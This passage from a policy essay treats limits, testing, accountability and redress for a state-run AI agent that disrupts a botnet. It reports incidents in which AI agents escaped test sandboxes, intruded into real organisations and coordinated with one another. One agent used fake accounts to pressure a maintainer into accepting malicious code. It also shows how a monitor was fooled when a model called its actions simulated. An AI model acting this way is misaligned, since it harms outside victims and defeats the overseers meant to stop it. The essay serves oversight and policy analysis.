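| Detailed, tamper-proof logs | A record of why the agent suspended each server |
| Only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | A reason to leave the clinic's server off the list |
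| Stronger penalties for contractors | A financial reason to respect the limits |
| Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits | Notice to Congress if the agent suspends the wrong server |

These guardrails would considerably improve on the memorandum behind the programme, which does not mention AI agents. They also support one another. For example, penalties are hard to impose without logs of what the contractor's agent did.

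Several of these limits need more detail before they could bind an agent. Certification covers the AI system, so a certified agent could still receive a bad target list. The certificate should also lapse whenever the developer changes the model. The "clearly outweighs" standard is proportionality with a safety margin, which is sensible for officials but can't be checked by software. The reports go to congressional committees, with as much public disclosure as possible, but not directly to the clinic or its government.

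The eight guardrails' main omission is a check before each action. Monitoring and shutdown both depend on someone reacting after the agent has started to go wrong, and the agent may act too quickly for them to respond in time. The guardrail on intervention mentions the ability to "constrain" a system, which officials could interpret as including a permission layer, but the text gives operators this ability for use "if needed". A ninth guardrail could require software outside the agent to confirm that each action matches the approved plan before it reaches a foreign system.

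## Testing the limits and answering for failures

Software outside the agent can block forbidden actions, but officials also need to know how often the agent will attempt one and how often an attempt will succeed. A reviewer can estimate both by running practice operations in which the agent has a chance to break the rules. In 2026, tests of AI models' hacking ability went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The records of those tests are now the best public evidence of how agents behave when they can exceed their limits.

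### The 2026 incidents

In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off some of the safeguards in public versions to measure everything the model can do.

In July, agents running on OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and took on one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. When one agent paused over an action it had described as unauthorised, another told it to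 go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it open.

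Three Anthropic models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued the attack in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet was real, then concluded that the internet was simulated and published the software. An internal research model recognised late in its run that its target was a real company and stopped. The research model was the newest, so Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

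Later tests weakened that suggestion. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Its decision to stop may therefore have been luck. In the same September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, which it had based on their written reasoning. It also reported a fourth incident, which brought the number of runs to seven, in records that the first search had missed.

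### One in 23,500 and 82 per cent

The September assessment contains a much higher figure, which comes from a new simulated exercise rather than a rerun of the original tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Anthropic had built the exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, and an automated tester actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did serious harm in 31 and 33 per cent of runs.

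One in 23,500 ordinary test runs ended in a breach. In most of those runs, the model probably had no open route to a real target or no reason to look for one. The 82 per cent figure measures how often Mythos 5 did harm once testers supplied both the opportunity and the temptation. A single model could produce both rates. If such conditions arose by accident in one run in 20,000, and the model did harm in 82 per cent of those cases, the overall rate would be 0.82 ÷ 20,000, or about one in 24,400.

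The British tests show how much opportunity matters. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across all the models, there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and an OpenAI model took two of the actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

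In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm. But the fake accounts were an influence operation that nobody had asked for, so a ban on false personas should apply to cyber agents as well.

Before releasing the botnet agent, officials need to estimate how often it will be tempted to exceed its limits and what it will do when that happens. Suppose ten of the 50 servers cannot be reached by permitted means, and the agent exceeds its limits in 30 per cent of such cases. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A low average violation rate across thousands of easy exercises would not reveal this risk.

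### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no violation. If the true chance of a violation is p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small values of p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk from the self-copying tool would therefore take about 300 clean runs, and ruling out a 0.005 per cent risk of war would take about 60,000.

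A violation during the test doesn't make the result useless, but it raises the number of trials needed.

| Violations seen | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 126,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand so that they can't keep going until the figures look good. They also have to start again whenever the developer changes the model. If 20 successive versions each break a rule in 1 per cent of trials, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get through 300 trials without a violation.

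The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial covers one server, an agent with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one violation across 50 servers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Trials are independent only if they differ in ways that matter. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they mostly revealed the same weakness. Running a single clinic scenario 300 times would reveal little about how the agent treats a power company.

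Testing the agent and the permission layer separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one set of 300 trials shows that the agent attempts a forbidden action less than 1 per cent of the time, and another set of 300 shows that the layer misses less than 1 per cent of forbidden requests. Together they should fail less than 0.01 per cent of the time, which would take about 30,000 trials to show directly.

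This shortcut works only if the agent and the check on it fail independently. A check that takes account of the agent's explanation can fail in the same cases as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, and Anthropic found that it would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the real incident, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

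### Why the field may differ from the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real operation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended investigating this problem more deeply when it reviewed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusions if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, a record that a secret military agent lacks.

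XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested made newer models behave better than Mythos 5. If awareness explains it, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

Models may also behave worse in a test because they think nothing in it is real. In all the harmful runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. The results could therefore look too pessimistic, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions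 a simulation. This advice is clearly right for a state's agent, since an agent that excuses harm as simulated could mistake the clinic for part of an exercise.

Tests should also last as long as the operation, because a limit that appears only in the opening instructions may have little effect by the time the agent reaches server 31. Anthropic's affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In replays of Mythos 5's run, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. The permission layer should therefore apply the limit at every step.

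Agents also need a way to end impossible tasks. When Anthropic told the research model that it could do so without penalty, the model stopped every time within four steps of finding its target gone. In replays that started later, when it was already trying to work out whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps only 40 per cent of the time. From the start, the botnet agent should be able to report "server unreachable" as an acceptable result.

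Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, make sure that each task has a solution, state the permitted targets as instructions, and have a live monitor end any run that goes beyond those targets. These are good rules for preventing accidents, but reviewers also need to see how an agent handles a task with no solution. They should run those tests where every system is simulated.

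Even realistic tests can't anticipate an opponent who adapts. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the agent will face, but the gang will look for the conditions in which the agent does worst. Dotterrer and colleagues cite 2025 research in which a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent. A clean result against known attacks should therefore expire after a few months, even if nobody has changed the agent.

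### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point, see a control deficit, a gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. Testing is only one part of closing that gap. The table shows how each of the deficit's four dimensions makes the others harder to fix.

| Dimension | The problem | Effect on the other dimensions |
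|---|---|---|
| Technical limits and vulnerabilities | Agents perform inconsistently, and opponents can manipulate them | Operators can't predict failures, so they have little reason to trust the agent |
| Trust | Operators can't see why an agent acted, and lose confidence after a choice they find unethical | Organisations delay using agents, so rule-writers gain little experience |
| Governance | Existing rules assume that a person reasons about each decision | Developers have no clear requirements to build and test against |
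| Dual use and escalation | Advances that help defenders also help attackers with less skill | Rivals adopt agents, which leaves less time to solve the other problems |

The July incidents have made part of this analysis outdated. Dotterrer and colleagues thought agents still struggled to sustain operations with many stages, but the agents that reached Hugging Face kept going for days. That weakness is no longer much of a safeguard, and excessive persistence is now a danger too.

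Low trust in an agent is a deficit only if the agent deserves more. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI system more when its programming included their team's ethical code. That finding concerns people's confidence in the system, not how well it followed the code. Officers should trust an agent as far as its test results justify, so a commander has good reason to distrust an untested one.

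Dotterrer and colleagues also argue that rule-writers need experience of real use to get the rules right. Much of that experience can come from exercises and from defensive work on the state's own networks, where a mistake doesn't harm a foreign clinic, so their argument need not become a reason to deploy agents first and regulate them later.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the botnet agent has passed its tests, but a flaw in the permission layer lets it suspend the clinic's server for a whole day. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In his view, developers can't fairly be blamed for a choice the system made by itself, a commander can't fairly be blamed for a choice nobody could predict or control, and punishing a machine achieves nothing. In Dubber and Lazar's summary of the argument, using such weapons violates a fundamental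 requirement of war if no human can justly answer for what they do.

Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, replied in 2013 that armed forces already divide responsibility along a chain of command, so people who set the conditions for an act share responsibility for it. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued instead in 2016 that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design and manufacture accordingly.

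The 2026 incidents mostly support Schulzke. People made decisions that allowed the attack on Hugging Face to happen, although no human directed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded models during training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

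Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without certain exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. It released the version without them, largely because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Blaming anyone involved as if they had ordered an intrusion would be unfair, but each organisation can answer for its own decisions.

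For an operation against the botnet, those decisions would divide roughly as follows.

| Who | What they answer for | Excuse they should not be able to use |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Releasing this agent, on this evidence, against these targets | "Nobody could have predicted that particular action" |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and which weaknesses it disclosed | "The customer chose the targets" |
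| Contractor | Setting up the limits correctly, watching the agent and stopping it | "The government had certified the system" |
| State | The whole operation, including harm for which no individual is to blame | "The agent exceeded its orders" |

It is easier to hold commanders responsible for an agent's mistakes if they have signed a statement of the risk. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule on each of 50 servers, the commander who releases it should have to sign a statement that the chance of at least one violation is about 40 per cent. The commander still couldn't predict which server the agent would get wrong, but could no longer claim that the mistake was unforeseeable.

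Sparrow's argument still has some force. Four people may each make a small mistake, and their combined blame may still seem too small for a patient's serious injury. The state has to take responsibility for the rest. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its officials, and for companies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, even if they exceed their instructions. But this applies only to breaches of international law, and a government that takes the British view of sovereignty might deny that any breach occurred. It should therefore promise before the operation to answer for any unplanned harm, whether or not the act was lawful.

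### Duties after the operation

Writers on limited force call the principles that apply after it ends *jus post vim*. For an agent that has broken its limits, these principles mean stopping, notifying the victims, repairing the damage and compensating for what can't be repaired.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs that a model might have reached the internet, before it knew what the model had done. OpenAI's staff had let their evaluation continue in June, and the company later conceded that it could have responded faster to early signals. The American memorandum requires a company that discovers an operation has overstepped to stop it and notify the government. A state should go further and suspend every agent with the same model or rules until somebody understands the cause.

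A lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent has kept within its limits, because victims may not notice an intrusion. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its own involvement. But of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that the company had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, and Anthropic sent its notifications on 27 July.

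The acting state should tell the clinic within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, what the agent changed, how to reverse it and whom to call. If revealing its identity would endanger an ongoing operation, the state could first send the technical details through the host country's emergency response team and identify itself later. The clinic's staff would at least not waste days looking for a fault in their own software.

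Repair starts with the working copy the agent saved and includes removing anything the agent left behind. The state should ask the clinic before sending an agent or a technician back into the server, because a second entry without consent would repeat the original wrong. Some owners will prefer to hire their own technician and send the state the bill. OpenAI (2026) reported that it was working with Hugging Face to investigate the intrusion. This kind of cooperation is possible only when the victim knows who is offering help.

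Compensation would usually be affordable. If the clinic loses 200 appointments worth $60 each and pays a technician $3,000, it loses $15,000, about 4 per cent of the $350,000 in theft that the operation was meant to prevent. The state should set the money aside beforehand, pay the clinic promptly, and then recover what it can from a careless contractor or developer. Patients who suffered from the delay need separate compensation. The agency should also lose its permission to run the agent until the agent passes new tests, so that payment does not become a fee for breaking the rules.

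Secrecy makes all of this harder, because the clinic can't claim compensation from a state it can't identify, and outsiders can't examine a classified log. OpenAI's incident was public enough for Alabama's attorney general to subpoena the company within weeks, Axios reports, but a foreign clinic would have little hope of forcing a secret government programme to hand over documents.

An operator's first account may also be too favourable, even if it is honest. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it had agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Outside review is weaker when the operator controls it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,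 Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the review was based solely on the company's own internal report.

For a secret operation, the reviewer could be an inspector from outside the agency who has a security clearance and full access to the logs, and whose findings the agency can't veto. The inspector could keep the targets secret and still publish yearly totals of violations, victims notified and compensation paid. The totals should include the number of operations, because ten violations in 100 operations would be a reason to withdraw the agent, while ten in 100,000 might not be.
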